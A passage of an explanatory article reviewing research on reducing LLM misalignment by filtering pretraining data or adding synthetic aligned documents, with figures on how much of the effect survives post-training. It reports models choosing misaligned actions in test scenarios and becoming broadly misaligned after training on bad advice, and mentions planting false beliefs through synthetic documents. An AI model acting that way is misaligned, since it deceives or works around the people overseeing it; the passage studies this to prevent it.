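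The distinction between facts and dispositions is less clear than it looks. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a partial replication of the April 2025 work, argues that language models have a collection of tendencies to act as if something were true, rather than definite beliefs that anyone can easily check. If so, a model trained to say "beetles" may have acquired a new tendency that suppresses the old knowledge without removing it. Only a relearning test could show that the old knowledge was gone.

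### Are two-option questions too shallow?

Choosing a letter in response to a short scenario is very different from acting in the world. Tice and colleagues acknowledge this and say their models were too small for tests involving long tasks with tools. The misaligned option is also easy to identify. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 picked it less than 1% of the time when instructed to be a harmless assistant, and 99% of the time when asked what a misaligned AI would choose.

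The researchers see those figures as a sign that the questions measure obvious misalignment. But the figures also mean that a simple rule, such as preferring the action that keeps humans informed, could produce a very low misalignment rate. The textbook questions don't rule this out. They describe scenarios that the synthetic documents did not cover, but the same model wrote them in the same format, and the same rule would answer most of them.

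Other results suggest that the effect depends on how closely the documents resemble the test. Tice and colleagues added about 880 million tokens of fiction to midtraining in one variant, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. The fiction worked far less well than the documents based on the scenarios, although there was more of it. The scenario documents also made little difference to five general personality traits, such as openness and agreeableness.

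The added documents had an advantage over the filter because they were written for many of the test questions. The contrast between 9% and 31% therefore probably exaggerates how much better adding documents is than filtering at changing behaviour in general.

Still, models' answers to the questions do change when they misbehave elsewhere. Tice and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations, which is known to make models behave badly on unrelated subjects. After this training, the models also picked the misaligned action in the scenarios much more often.

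Work on larger models suggests that documents can affect more than answers to such questions. Anthropic reports training Claude on synthetic documents that reflect its constitution, a written account of how Claude should behave, followed by example conversations and reinforcement learning. All three steps lowered misalignment in test scenarios unlike those in training. In separate work, Anthropic describes two models that adopted different values despite identical alignment training, because they had first been midtrained on documents that described different intentions for their behaviour.

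How far such changes spread is less certain. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on liberal or conservative conversations. Their political shift weakened as the questions moved further from the training material, though their results on a separate test of gender bias still changed. All of these experiments added text, so they support the view that adding text late in training can change behaviour, but they don't show the effect of omitting it.

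### Does later training undo a late change?

Post-training partly reversed the effect of every change that Tice and colleagues made. The comparison between base and post-trained models is fairest when the post-trained models are addressed as an AI assistant, since the base models' prompts also called them an AI. The table shows how far each change lowered the misalignment rate below that of the unfiltered model at the same stage.

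| Change | Base model | After post-training | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered throughout | 13.8 points | 9.6 points | 70% |
| Aligned examples throughout | 35.5 points | 28.6 points | 81% |
| Aligned examples in midtraining | 38.7 points | 20.8 points | 54% |
| Aligned examples in continuation | 43.8 points | 26.6 points | 61% |

The late changes lost more of their effect than the early ones, so the objection is partly right. But the continuation still left an improvement nearly three times as large as filtering did. Being added late also can't be the only cause of the loss, because the midtraining documents came earlier than those in the continuation and lost slightly more of their effect. The continuation concentrated its documents in 240 steps, where they made up half the text instead of 1%, and this may have made the change more durable. With no system prompt, only 30% of the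 filter's effect remained, so the share that remains also depends on how the researchers ask the questions.

After post-training, Tice and colleagues trained the models on another 728 million tokens of Python exercises and multiple-choice questions, and misalignment rates stayed roughly the same. This contrasts with earlier work suggesting that models tend to revert to the behavior they learned in pretraining when trained further.

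Training on bad advice was much more damaging. It made all four main models broadly misaligned, including the filtered model and the one given aligned examples throughout pretraining, and none resisted consistently better than the others. Tice and colleagues didn't include the late versions in this experiment, but if adding documents throughout pretraining gave no reliable protection, there is little reason to expect more from adding them in continued training.

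A researcher could use the relearning test to compare how durable the changes are. Each aligned model would train on the same misaligned documents until its misalignment rate returned to 45%, and the number of tokens it needed would measure its resistance. If the model with late examples needed far fewer tokens than the one with examples throughout, the late change would be less durable, even though the two models scored almost the same after post-training.
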